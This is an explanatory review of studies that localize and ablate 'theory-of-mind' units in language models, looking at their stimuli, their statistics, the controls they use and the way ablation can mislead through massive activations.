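Removing the top units did not do significantly more harm than removing the random or bottom units on any of the three benchmarks. The arithmetic results were worse for the method, because removing the bottom units did significantly more harm on MATH than removing the top or random ones. The team also tested five vision-language models with up to 90 billion parameters, but only on the two visual benchmarks, so those results add no evidence about theory of mind.

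To test whether the localizers distinguish the two abilities, Jamaa and colleagues also removed the units selected by the arithmetic localizer and gave the models the belief questions. Average accuracy fell further on all three benchmarks than when the theory-of-mind units were removed. If the theory-of-mind localizer had found units that matter especially for beliefs, removing those units should have hurt accuracy more. Some harm from removing the arithmetic units was to be expected, since the human multiple-demand network responds to many kinds of difficult tasks, and a story with several characters may well be difficult.

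The null result is limited evidence against a small effect, because a paired test with eleven models detects only large or very consistent differences. If the models varied as much as in the first study, the average gap would have to be about 12 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The steadier random baseline probably lowers that threshold, but the test could easily miss an average gap of 3 points, like the one across all ten models in the first study.

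### Why the results differ

Both teams selected units from the same stories in the same way and set them to zero. The main differences are in what came afterwards:

| | AlKhamissi and colleagues | Jamaa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models given belief questions | 10, with 3 to 13 billion parameters | 11, with 3 to 72 billion parameters |
| Units removed | Top 1%, also top 2% | Top 1% |
| Control units | Random, 3 draws | Random, 15 draws, and the bottom 1% |
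| Belief questions | ToMi: 231 false-belief, 389 true-belief | ToMi: 231 false-belief; OpenToM: 686; FANToM: 642 |
| Scoring | The more probable of two answers | The letter the model generates |
| Statistical comparison | Separate tests for groups of 4 and 6 models | Paired tests across all 11 models |
| Reported result | Expected drop in 4 models | No significant extra harm from top units |

The choice of models may account for much of the disagreement. Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-Mini, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B appear in both studies, but only Llama-3.1-8B had shown the expected drop in the first. In that study, removing theory-of-mind units lowered the four models' scores on false-belief questions by an average of 14.6 points, while removing random units lowered them by 19.4. For these four models, then, the first study supports the localizer no more than the second does. Jamaa and colleagues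 did not retest Mistral-7B, Gemma-1.1-7B or Llama-2-13B, so the effect in those three could still be real.

Jamaa and colleagues labelled the possible answers with letters and had the model produce one, to check that it understood the prompt and could pick an option. But a damaged model that no longer replies with a letter loses points even if it could still work out what Anne believes. The first study's scoring hides this damage, because even a badly broken model assigns one of the two answers a higher probability and will be right about half the time. With letter scoring, general damage therefore lowers scores in every condition, which could hide a specific loss of belief reasoning.

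Both studies use the 231 ToMi questions and four of the same models, so it would be easy to isolate the effect of the scoring method by scoring the same damaged models both ways.

Jamaa and colleagues used only the false-belief questions from ToMi, so they had no true-belief questions for comparison. On their set, a model that always names the object's original location should score close to 100% without representing anyone's beliefs, and removing theory-of-mind units need not affect its ability to follow that rule.

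Shortcuts are a wider problem in theory-of-mind benchmarks. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (*From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, 2026) had a language model propose simple rules for answering eight of them. They counted a rule as a shortcut if it scored at least 20 points higher than guessing or always giving the most common answer. They also looked for giveaways in the wording. Their audit flagged ToMi and FANToM but not OpenToM.

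ToMi has other weaknesses. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023) points out that its stories can leave unclear which room a container is in, so a model may need more than belief tracking to reach the official answer. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023) criticizes ToMi for using only stories about objects that change place and for lacking control conditions.

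OpenToM may be too hard for the smaller models. Zhong and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, which both localizer studies also used, on its simpler questions about an object's location. The models scored 51% and 49% when asked what one character believes, close to the score expected from guessing between two options. If they also started near chance on the questions Jamaa and colleagues selected, removing units could hardly lower their scores. This could not explain the results for every model, but it would pull the average difference towards zero.

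The bottom units are probably those that respond more strongly to photograph stories than to belief stories, which would make them a poor baseline. Photograph stories are about objects and scenes, and ToMi asks where an object is, so removing units that track objects might well hurt performance. The harm from removing the bottom units is therefore less puzzling than the team suggests. The comparison with random units doesn't have this problem, and it also showed no distinct effect from removing the top units.

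### Too few stories, or too narrow?

Jamaa and colleagues suggest that the stimuli are the problem. They would add multiplication, division, logic puzzles and memory tasks to the arithmetic stimuli. For theory of mind, they propose adding a second contrast, taken from brain imaging, which compares 48 stories about physical or emotional pain with 48 versions of the same stories without the pain. Researchers could then keep only the units that respond in both contrasts. A unit that reacts only to the word "believes" would probably not respond in the second.

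The small number of stories certainly weakens the theory-of-mind localizer. With ten stories of each kind, about 1% of unselective units would exceed a t of 2.55 by chance. A unit that does respond more strongly to belief stories would need a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations between the two kinds to reach that value on average. The language localizer uses 240 texts of each kind, so a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations is enough to reach the equivalent 1% cutoff. The theory-of-mind localizer could therefore miss many units with real but moderate preferences and select units that scored high by chance instead.

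But more stimuli alone may not help. The arithmetic localizer had 100 sums of each kind, ten times as many as the theory-of-mind localizer had stories, yet removing its top units harmed MATH performance less than removing its bottom units. The hard sums differ from the easy ones mainly in having larger numbers, so adding more of them would measure the effect of larger numbers more precisely without better capturing difficulty in general.

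To test whether the small number of stories explains the failure for theory of mind, a researcher could cut the language localizer to ten texts of each kind, remove the units it selects, and repeat this with many different sets of ten. If language performance still collapsed, ten texts of each kind would be enough to find units that matter, and the small number of stories could not by itself explain the failure. If the effect disappeared, that explanation would be much more plausible.

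The reverse experiment is to enlarge the theory-of-mind set while keeping the models, questions and scoring fixed. If the set is too small, then as it grows, the units selected using each half should become more similar, and the gap between the effects of removing selected and random units should widen. To test whether the stories cover too narrow a range of subjects, a researcher would vary the subjects while keeping the number of stories constant. Tsvilodub and colleagues later used about 1,400 stimuli, but they also changed the models, the controls and the rule for selecting units.

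The choice of units may also be at fault. Jamaa and colleagues acknowledge that they looked only at the output of each transformer block, and they suggest examining activations inside the blocks. Han, Andreas and colleagues examined these in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters (*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, 2026). They ranked the neurons inside the MLPs by their estimated influence on the answer, rather than by their response to a contrast, and disabled the top 0.1% for each task. Disabling neurons chosen for one social task lowered accuracy by an average of 7.9 points on other social tasks, compared with 2.0 points on language, physical and formal reasoning tasks.

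This makes it harder to argue that language models have no components that matter more for social reasoning than for other things. It is weaker evidence about beliefs in particular, because only two of the nine social tasks were about beliefs and goals, while the others covered emotions, relationships and social norms. The effect was also the smallest of the four domains, compared with 32.0 points for formal reasoning and 20.4 for language. Han and colleagues changed the models, the tasks, the kind of unit and the ranking method all at once, so we can't tell which change made the difference.

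## Do larger and more varied stimulus sets give a clearer result?

Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced the twenty original stories with 1,400 new items about four kinds of social situation. Across 20 models, removing the units they selected lowered theory-of-mind scores more than removing control units did. Neither earlier study found this difference across all its models. However, the difference is small, and the average difference would nearly disappear without one suite of 200 items.

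### Fourteen sets of a hundred

The items imitate stories that had already worked in brain-scanning studies. The team gave GPT-5, a language model, five examples of each type and had it write more, until each of 14 sets contained 100 items. Each item has a short story, a question or unfinished statement, and the possible answers.

| Suite | Target sets | Control sets |
|---|---|---|
| Latent beliefs | False beliefs; desires | Outdated pictures and signs; descriptions of people; mechanical causes; descriptions of animals and objects |
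| Communicative intent | Deceptive remarks; ironic remarks | Literal remarks; irrelevant remarks |
| Game beliefs | What a player believes | What a player receives |
| Moral intent | Knowingly harming someone | Accidentally harming oneself |

The descriptions of people fix a weakness of the original localizer by putting people in the control stories. One describes a woman in a yellow raincoat and asks what colour the raincoat is.

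To check the generated stories, the team compared their sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that summarize a text's content) with those of the originals. Only the generated descriptions of people were clearly separate from the originals, because the originals covered physical appearance while the new ones also covered things like habits. The generated stories therefore mostly resemble the originals, but this check can't show whether target stories are well matched to their controls. The team also had not tested whether the new stories activate the theory-of-mind regions in people.

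### One story, two questions

The games suite has the closest matching. It is based on an experiment in *Mentalizing in an economic games context is associated with enhanced activation*, in which Chang, Armaos and colleagues (2023) scanned people reading about players of two economic games. In one, the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide some money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer, with neither getting anything if it is rejected. Participants answered questions about a player's false belief or about a player's earnings. The belief condition produced more activity in the left temporo-parietal junction and the medial prefrontal cortex, and this activity overlapped with the response to ordinary belief stories.

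In the pair about Nora and Ben, where a glitch cuts Nora's offer to 1 euro and Ben rejects it, the two versions differ only at the end:

- **Target:** "Ben evidently believes that", with the options that Nora is trying to cheat him or that a glitch reduced the offer.
- **Control:** "Ben will now have", with the options 1 euro or 0 euros.

This matching rules out many of the accidental differences between Barbara's shoes and the islands near Titan.

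It leaves the difference between the endings in place. The team recorded each unit at the last token before the answer, which in the chat models comes at the end of the unfinished statement. After "believes that", the model has to continue with a clause about somebody's motives, and after "will now have", with an amount of money. A unit that helps to choose between those continuations could activate differently for the two statements in every pair without helping to work out what Ben thinks. Such a unit would even score well on the paired test, because its difference is consistent. A stricter pair could contrast "According to Ben, Nora entered an offer of" with "In fact, Nora entered an offer of", and give both the same two amounts as options.

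The control question also requires a calculation. In an online pilot by Chang and colleagues, people took about 25 seconds to answer questions about earnings in the other game, the trust game, and 15 seconds to answer questions about beliefs, so the team simplified the arithmetic. Because Tsvilodub and colleagues ignore the sign of *t*, their "theory-of-mind" units may include some that respond more to calculating who gets how much than to reasoning about beliefs.

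The moral-intent pairs are less closely matched. In one target story, Anna urges a friend onto a rock ledge she believes is unsafe, and the friend falls to her death. In the control, Anna steps onto the ledge herself and dies. The setting is the same, but the victim, Anna's stated belief and the question all change.

### Comparing every target with every control

With several target and control sets, the simple method pools all the targets, pools all the controls and computes one *t* for each unit. A unit can then score well because of a single control set. The minimum statistic is meant to prevent this. It compares every target set with every control set and gives the unit its lowest *t*:

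m = min T(target set j, control set k), over all j and k.

Suppose there are two target sets, false beliefs and desires, and two control sets, photographs and descriptions of people. This gives four comparisons. The values below are invented, for sets of 100 stories with equal spread:

| Unit | Beliefs vs photographs | Beliefs vs people | Desires vs photographs | Desires vs people | Pooled *t* | Minimum |
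|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.1 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| B | 6.0 | 0.3 | 5.5 | −0.2 | 3.9 | −0.2 |
| C | −3.0 | 1.0 | −4.5 | −0.5 | −2.4 | −4.5 |

Unit A responds more to both kinds of mental state than to either control. Unit B responds to people, whether or not the story concerns their minds. Pooling gives Unit B a high score because half of the control stories don't emphasize people, but Unit B's minimum is close to zero. With a threshold of about 2 (before any correction for testing many units), only Unit A passes.

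The method comes from brain imaging. Nichols, Brett and colleagues (2005), in *Valid Conjunction Inference with the Minimum Statistic*, criticized a test that researchers had widely used to claim that a brain region responds in both of two tasks. A significant result on that test implied only that at least one of the effects was real. To claim that the region responds in both tasks, researchers need each comparison to be significant by itself, which is the same as requiring the smallest test statistic to pass the ordinary threshold.

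This reasoning holds when the minimum is positive. However, Tsvilodub and colleagues rank significant units by the absolute value of the minimum here too. Unit C, which responds most to photographs, has a minimum of −4.5, so it would rank above A with an absolute value of 4.5. That minimum shows only that one target set produced a weaker response than one control set. The rule as written therefore doesn't guarantee that a selected unit prefers every target to every control, but requiring a positive minimum would.

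The units selected by the simple and strict methods overlapped by about half for latent beliefs and two thirds for communicative intent. Ablating either set had similar effects.

### Do the units respond to new stories?

The team ran eight localizers. Five used the simple method, with one for each suite and one for all 1,400 items together. The other three used the minimum statistic, with one for latent beliefs, one for communicative intent and one for those two suites combined.

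The team tested whether the selections were stable by dividing the stories into ten parts, selecting units using nine of them and testing for a difference on the tenth, holding out each part in turn. The difference was significant in at least nine of the ten rounds for game beliefs, moral intent and the full collection. It was significant in at least eight for the simple versions of the other two suites, but in only five to seven for the minimum-statistic versions. A coding error prevented the team from reporting a result for the combined minimum-statistic localizer.

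Testing units on held-out stories is better than selecting them from ten stories without checking that they generalize, and it avoids circular analysis. But GPT-5 wrote the held-out stories from the same kind of prompt, so they share whatever accidental differences the other stories have. A unit that responds to the words "believes that" would pass the test as easily as one that represents beliefs.

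The communicative-intent suite shows this problem particularly clearly. In every item, the model is asked whether a remark was literal, deceitful, ironic or meaningless. The correct answer is always "deceitful" or "ironic" for the targets and "literal" or "meaningless" for the controls, so at the last token a model that understands the story is about to produce a different word in each condition. The suite's selected units were concentrated in the last layers, where one would expect to find units that help produce the answer.

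### Removing the units from 20 models

Tsvilodub and colleagues used the ablation experiment to test whether theory-of-mind units also serve pragmatics, the understanding of what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as in irony or an indirect request. They call this possibility the functional integration hypothesis. The alternative, functional specialization, is that models use different mechanisms for theory of mind and pragmatics.

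They first compared the scores of 48 intact models. Models that did better on theory of mind also tended to do better on pragmatics (correlation 0.68). After accounting for model size and type of training, theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than general language scores did. These results fit functional integration, but the team acknowledges that a general reasoning ability that helps with both kinds of task could also explain them.

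They ablated units in ten base and ten fine-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen, Falcon and Gemma families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They tested each model on 19 to 24 theory-of-mind and pragmatics datasets where it scored above chance before ablation. This avoids a weakness of the earlier studies, in which some models' scores had little room to fall. As a control, they ablated an equal number of units whose *t* or minimum was closest to zero. They measured general language ability with BLiMP and with SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another.

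They made six predictions and estimated each effect over all the models and localizers:

| Prediction | Estimate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Theory-of-mind ablation lowers theory-of-mind scores | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| It lowers them more than control ablation does | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Theory-of-mind ablation lowers pragmatics scores | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| It lowers them more than control ablation does | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
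| Theory-of-mind ablation does not lower general language scores | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 |
| It lowers pragmatics scores more than general language scores | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 |

A positive number means a drop in performance or, in the comparisons, a larger drop. Given the data and the statistical model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in the credible interval. The team counts an effect as credible if the interval excludes zero.

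The estimates come from a beta regression, which by default works in log-odds, not percentage points. For a model that answers 70% of theory-of-mind questions correctly, a drop of 0.25 in log-odds lowers accuracy to about 64.5%.

The second row implies that control ablation lowered scores by about 0.19, since theory-of-mind ablation lowered them by 0.25, which was 0.06 more. The same model would fall to about 66% after losing units chosen because they respond about equally to both sides of the contrast. So about three quarters of the drop is unrelated to the units' selectivity. The proportion is the same for pragmatics (0.23 of 0.30).

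It was also much the same for false-belief questions in the study by AlKhamissi and colleagues. The models, tests and controls differ too much for an exact comparison, but there is little sign that using seventy times as many stimuli made the typical selection more specific. The precision did improve, since the new interval excludes zero.

Even this interval may be too narrow, because the regression accounts for a model's size and whether it was fine-tuned, but not for which model produced each score. Each model contributes scores on roughly twenty datasets under every ablation, and these scores are not independent evidence about how other models would respond. A regression that let the effect vary between models would better test whether the 0.06 estimate generalizes.

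### Three localizers out of eight

The average hides large differences between localizers. In the table below, the control column is the first column minus the difference, and the last two columns include the team's credible intervals:

| Localizer | Drop in theory of mind | Drop under control ablation | Difference | Drop in general language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game beliefs | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.49 (0.36 to 0.61) | 0.36 (0.06 to 0.64) |
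| Latent beliefs, simple | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.40) | 0.20 (−0.10 to 0.50) |
| Latent beliefs, minimum | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.27) | 0.18 (−0.12 to 0.47) |
| Latent beliefs and communicative intent, minimum | 0.14 | 0.18 | −0.04 (−0.17 to 0.09) | 0.04 (−0.26 to 0.33) |
| All four suites | 0.22 | 0.27 | −0.05 (−0.19 to 0.08) | 0.10 (−0.19 to 0.40) |
| Communicative intent, simple | 0.14 | 0.19 | −0.05 (−0.19 to 0.08) | 0.03 (−0.26 to 0.32) |
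| Moral intent | 0.19 | 0.30 | −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.02) | 0.08 (−0.22 to 0.38) |
| Communicative intent, minimum | 0.08 | 0.20 | −0.12 (−0.24 to 0.02) | 0.03 (−0.27 to 0.33) |

Removing the localizer's units did more damage than removing control units for only the top three localizers, and two of those use the same stories. For the other five, removing the control units did slightly more damage, though all five intervals include zero. The eight differences average 0.07, close to the overall estimate. Without the game beliefs localizer, the average falls below 0.01.

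The number of stimuli does not explain this pattern. Game beliefs has 200 items and the largest effect, while the pooled localizer uses all 1,400 and has no effect beyond that of its control. If the four suites shared a theory-of-mind component, pooling them should make it easier to detect, because each suite's accidental differences would count for less. The pooled localizer's failure suggests that the suites select different things, or that any component they share is too weak to dominate the ranking.

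Part of the variation comes from the control units, which caused drops ranging from 0.07 to 0.30 even though all of them were chosen because they barely respond to the contrast. Latent beliefs looks better than moral intent partly because its control units happened to cause a smaller drop. If the average control drop of about 0.18 were used for every localizer, the advantage of the simple latent-beliefs localizer would shrink from 0.27 to 0.16, while game beliefs would still have an advantage of 0.41. Several random control sets for each localizer, like the 15 that Jamaa and colleagues used, would make these comparisons more reliable.

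The pragmatics results follow the same pattern. With the communicative intent suite under the minimum statistic, theory-of-mind ablation also hurt pragmatics credibility less than control ablation did (a difference of −0.13, from −0.26 to −0.01). This suite had seemed the most relevant to pragmatics, and Tsvilodub and colleagues call its failure puzzling. It would be less puzzling if the selected units mainly helped produce the four answer labels, which the other tests rarely need.

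### Is general language spared?

A general failure to understand text would lower both theory-of-mind and pragmatics scores, so the case for shared social units depends heavily on the language tests. The interval for the drop in general language runs from −0.10 to 0.35, which includes zero but also a loss greater than the estimated loss in theory of mind. The team regards the fifth prediction as supported because the interval includes zero, but the result is inconclusive about whether language was affected.

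The sixth prediction, that pragmatics would decline more than general language, tests the difference directly. The interval for this difference also includes zero, so the prediction failed, although the team sees mild evidence for it. To show that general language was preserved, they could have set the smallest loss that would matter, say 0.05, and checked whether the whole interval for the language loss lay below it.

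The interval is so wide partly because there were only two language tests, compared with about twenty for the other abilities. In an earlier version of the paper, Tsvilodub and colleagues used only BLiMP, and the estimate for language was 0.15 with an even wider interval, from −0.17 to 0.49. More data gave a clearer result for the game-beliefs localizer. Its estimated effect on language was 0.37 with BLiMP alone, and the interval included zero. After the team added SNLI, the estimate was 0.36 and the interval excluded zero. So the game-beliefs localizer, which accounts for the average advantage in theory of mind, is also the only one that credibly damages general language.

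Neither BLiMP nor SNLI is a good match for the social tasks. BLiMP compares single sentences and SNLI uses pairs of sentences, whereas many theory-of-mind questions require a model to combine information from a whole story. Damage to that skill might barely affect scores on either test.

### Boxes without minds

The team therefore tried two more abilities on 13 of the models. One was analogical reasoning, such as choosing which word relates to "bird" as "jacket" relates to "clothing". The other was entity tracking, which means keeping track of things as their situation changes. Each entity-tracking item describes the contents of seven boxes and a series of changes, followed by a question about what is in one of the boxes. An example in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) involves no beliefs. Box 1 starts with a peach, then someone puts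 in a watch and moves an apple there from Box 0, so Box 1 now contains all three.

Removing the theory-of-mind units hurt performance on entity tracking about as much as on theory of mind and pragmatics. For most localizers, including the three that beat their controls, performance fell most on entity tracking. The effect on analogies was smaller or less consistent.

This suggests that the units keep track of who and what is where. To answer where Tom will look for his keys, a model has to connect the keys with the bowl where Tom left them and ignore the drawer Mia moved them to. Many theory-of-mind benchmarks consist largely of such questions. The way models solve the box task makes the connection plausible. CodeLlama-13B mostly gathers the relevant facts after it reads the question. Tang and colleagues found that it does not keep a running record of every box. At the last token before the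 answer, simple classifiers identified whether an object was in the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy, but located the mentioned objects across all the boxes less than 30% of the time. Tsvilodub and colleagues recorded their units at a similar point, just before the answer.

There are reasons to be cautious about this interpretation. The box task offers up to seven answers and many belief tasks offer only two, so a model that starts with a high score can lose more points on the box task. A larger loss there doesn't prove that the units matter more for boxes than for beliefs. Control questions also require a model to retrieve facts, and a contrast that kept only units with a stronger response to the targets should remove some of that shared demand. Pragmatics scores fell too, even though irony involves no moving objects. Perhaps the units help a model keep characters, objects and statements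 apart in a passage, which would be useful in all these tasks.

Tsvilodub and colleagues favour a more social interpretation. They see suggestive evidence of "social world models", representations of mental states that a model reuses across tasks. They note that the three successful localizers cover beliefs, perceptions, desires and emotions, and they propose that theory of mind and pragmatics share entity tracking as well as social reasoning. They also warn that their conclusions depend on whether the datasets measure these abilities, that simpler heuristics may solve some of the items, and that ablating a whole set of units gives only a coarse picture. All the material is in English, and some of the older benchmarks may have been in the models' training data.

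The same method could help decide between the two interpretations. A researcher could build a localizer from the boxes, contrasting descriptions in which objects move with descriptions in which they stay put, and remove the units it selects. If theory-of-mind scores fell as far as they do without the game-beliefs units, there would be little reason to call the game-beliefs units social. If removing the game-beliefs units lowered scores on belief questions clearly more than removing the box units did, and the reverse held for box questions, the social interpretation would have much better support than it has now.

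## What does a loss of performance after ablation prove?

Suppose a researcher sets a model's theory-of-mind units to zero and its score on belief questions falls by 15 points. It is natural to conclude that those units helped the model reason about beliefs. Hanna and colleagues argue that this kind of conclusion can be badly wrong. Their target was the language units of AlKhamissi and colleagues, the localizer's clearest success, so the objection matters even more for the weaker theory-of-mind results. It runs as follows:

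1. Some coordinates are outlier dimensions, with values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer.
2. A method that looks for differences in activation tends to select these coordinates, because large values produce large differences.
3. Setting them to zero pushes the model outside the range of states it reaches on ordinary text. Merely storing these values less precisely can ruin its performance.
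4. The score may therefore collapse even if the units have nothing to do with the ability the researcher is testing.

There is good evidence that outliers exist and that zeroing them can wreck a model. Whether localizers select them is much less certain.

### Four numbers that break a model

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that Llama-2-7B produces up to four enormous activations on a text. They lie in two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,500, while a typical activation in the same layer is about 0.2. When the team set these four activations to zero in the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five sets of questions fell from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did not lower accuracy.

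The four activations have nearly the same values whatever the text is, so they can carry almost no information about its grammar or about what a character believes. When Sun and colleagues replaced them with their average values, accuracy stayed at 69%, so the model needs them only as constants. Yet by the usual standard of a localizer study, this would be a very strong result, because ablating the selected activations greatly reduces performance and ablating the controls has no effect.

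These massive activations differ from outlier dimensions, which have large values at many tokens. By the team's definition, Llama-2-7B has ten outlier dimensions, and they don't include the two coordinates with massive activations. Zeroing a unit at every token can remove either a massive activation or an outlier dimension.

Models vary greatly in how much they depend on massive activations. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on many more models and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Some of their results on Wikipedia articles:

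| Model | Intact | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.3 | 18,441 | 7.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.9 | 172 | 6.9 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.9 | 110 | 10.9 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6.1 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models zero ablation would break, so the same ablation can do almost no harm in one model and destroy performance in another, for reasons unrelated to any ability.

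### Does a t statistic favour outliers?

Ranking units by the raw difference in mean activation between belief and photograph stories favors units with very large activations. Across 100 texts, Sun and colleagues measured a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141 for the largest activation in Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.2 and 0.3 for an activation of median size. With ten stories of each kind, the typical chance difference is the standard deviation times √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 63 for the largest activation and 0.13 for the median one. The largest would therefore rank near the top almost every time, even if it responded identically to both kinds of story.

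The t statistic doesn't depend on scale, so by chance alone both activations would typically get a t of about 1 or −1. AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by t, so large activation values alone can't explain why these two were selected.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested whether some outlier units rank highest whatever the contrast. They took 1,000 grammatical sentences for each construction, arbitrarily labelled half of them "ungrammatical", and ran the localizer separately on two halves of this data. If the same outliers always ranked highest, the two selections would have shared many units. They shared 1.03%, close to the 1% expected from two random selections of 1% of units.

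The check makes it unlikely that the localizer selects outlier dimensions automatically, at least for measurements at the last token. But an outlier dimension may respond consistently to the contrast. The localizer will then select it correctly, and zeroing it may still do damage unrelated to that response.

Averaging over all tokens, as AlKhamissi and colleagues did for the stories, can also make a coordinate's average depend on the length of the text. An activation of 2,500 at the first token adds 25 to the average of a 100-token story and about 31 to that of an 80-token story. Llama-2-7B has one coordinate with a large positive value and one with a large negative value, so if either kind of story were consistently longer, one of the two coordinates would get a high t-value. Leaving the first few tokens out of the average would mostly remove this problem.

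### Zero, the mean, or a value from another story

An invented model with two units shows how much the type of ablation matters. In one story, Anne leaves before somebody moves the celery from the basket to the box. In the other, she stays and watches. Unit P is 1 if she leaves and −1 if she stays, while unit Q is 20 in both stories. To decide where Anne will look, the later layers compute

margin = 2P + (Q − 20),

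and the model answers "basket" if the margin is positive and "box" if it is negative. With both units intact, the margin is 2 when Anne leaves and −2 when she stays, so the model gets both stories right. This is what happens to the margin in the story where she leaves:

| Intervention | Applied to P | Applied to Q |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −18 |
| Mean ablation (average over both stories) | 0 | 2 |
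| Activation patching (value from the other story) | −2 | 2 |

Zero ablation makes Q look far more important than P. Without Q, the model answers "box" to both stories, so it gets every false-belief question wrong and every true-belief question right. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for exactly this pattern, but here it results from ablating Q, which carries no information about Anne.

Mean ablation no longer implicates Q. But the average of P is 0, a value P never takes, and a real model might perform badly when given such a value. Activation patching avoids this problem by replacing an activation with its value from another input, so each unit gets a value it does take. Patching P not only lowers performance but makes the model give the answer that fits the other story, which means that P carries the information that decides between the basket and the box.

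Mueller (2024) notes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers don't generally consider zero ablation principled unless a unit's default value is zero. Patching has a practical drawback, since it works best with two texts that differ only in the point being tested. Researchers could build such pairs from ToMi's stories, but the original belief and photograph stories have unrelated plots.

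### What should the controls match?

Removing an equal number of random units controls for little besides the number of units ablated. In Llama-2-7B, for example, massive activations persist in two coordinates from layer 2 to layer 30, which is 58 of the model's 131,072 units. A random 1% of units has about a 44% chance of including at least one of these. Random draws could therefore differ a lot in the damage they do, although zeroing one of these units in a middle layer may do less harm than zeroing all four massive activations at their source.

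Large activations might explain why removing random units lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score on false-belief questions by 35 points. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with a maximum of 30 to 40 in the last layers of Llama-3-8B.

Random sets are also distributed differently across layers. A localizer may select the same coordinate in many consecutive layers, and ablation then erases it again each time a block rebuilds it. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per layer, a random 1% of units covers about 1,100 different coordinates, most of which are ablated in only one layer each, so the model has much more opportunity to recover.

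A better control would match the selected units in average size, variance and layer. To match their layout too, a researcher could swap each selected coordinate for another of similar size and variance, and make the same swap in every layer. The largest outliers may have no match because so few exist. The simplest solution is to leave them out of the selection and see whether the effect remains.

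Researchers can also match ablations by overall damage. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compares how removing parts of a model affects comprehension and production, and controls for severity using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far an ablation shifts the model's next-token probabilities. If two ablations shift these probabilities equally but only one impairs performance on belief questions, general damage is a poor explanation for the impairment.

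Even a comparison with random units can overturn a result. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), researchers disturbed some of the models' units, and the resulting naming errors resembled those of people with aphasia. Overall, disturbing random units gave as good a match as disturbing units chosen by a localizer. Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, used grammatical contrasts on small bilingual models. Zeroing selected coordinates of the block outputs reduced accuracy by practically the same amount as zeroing random coordinates, but zeroing selected units inside the attention and MLP parts reduced it by about 3%, compared with less than 1% for random units. Studies that looked only at block outputs may therefore have missed a real effect.

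### Double dissociation

Even with a well-matched control, a larger loss on one task doesn't show that the ablated units are specialized for it. Suppose removing a set of units lowers a model's score by 15 points on belief questions and 3 points on grammar. Perhaps almost any damage to the model would lower the belief score more.

Now suppose that removing units B lowers the score on belief questions by 4 points and on grammar questions by 20. This is a double dissociation, because removing units A harms belief reasoning more than grammar and removing units B does the reverse. The two results can't both be explained by belief questions being more fragile, since belief scores should then have dropped more in both cases.

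The inference is strong but not conclusive. Belief scores might drop early under mild damage and then level off, while grammar scores hold steady until the damage is severe and then collapse. In that case, a mild ablation and a severe one could produce the same crossover. Matching the two ablations for severity avoids this problem.

No theory-of-mind localizer has passed such a test. Jamaa and colleagues came closest to running one, and found that removing the arithmetic units lowered belief scores more than removing the theory-of-mind units did. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) reports a partial result from a much smaller network that repeats words, in which researchers removed one unit at a time. The ablations caused more errors on invented words than on real ones, and none clearly did the opposite, so this was only a single dissociation. Removing unit 49 produced error rates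 of up to 80% on both kinds of word, so that unit is necessary but not specific to either kind.

### A stronger case: grammatical agreement

The best use of the method so far is on grammar. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of sentences for each of 67 constructions. The two sentences in a pair are nearly identical, as in "the keys are" and "the keys is", so a unit that responds only to their topic would respond about equally to both.

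They first checked whether the selection was stable by comparing the units chosen from each half of the pairs, which overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the construction. For the ablations, they selected units using one half and tested the model on the other to avoid circular analysis.

Zeroing the top 1% of units lowered performance by 7.6 points on average, against 1.7 for random units, but the loss varied widely between models. Gemma-3-4B lost 20.9 points and Mistral-7B lost 12.7. The other five models lost 3.9 on average, and one of them, DeepSeek-7B, lost only 0.8. Owen and colleagues found that zeroing massive activations seriously harms both Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B, so these outliers might have inflated the two models' losses. But Llama-3.2-3B is just as vulnerable and lost only about 4 points, so outliers can't be the whole explanation.

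The team's mean ablation can't settle the question because it gave every unit the same mean. If an outlier unit normally has a value of 20 and the overall mean is 0.0001, replacing its value with that mean is almost the same as zeroing it. In the five models where the mean was nearly zero, the two methods gave almost identical results (correlations of at least 0.988). Mean ablation of random units did more damage than zeroing them, 5.8 points instead of 1.7. The increase therefore probably comes from GPT2-XL and Gemma-3-4B, where the shared mean was further from zero. Giving each unit its own mean would be an easy and much better test.

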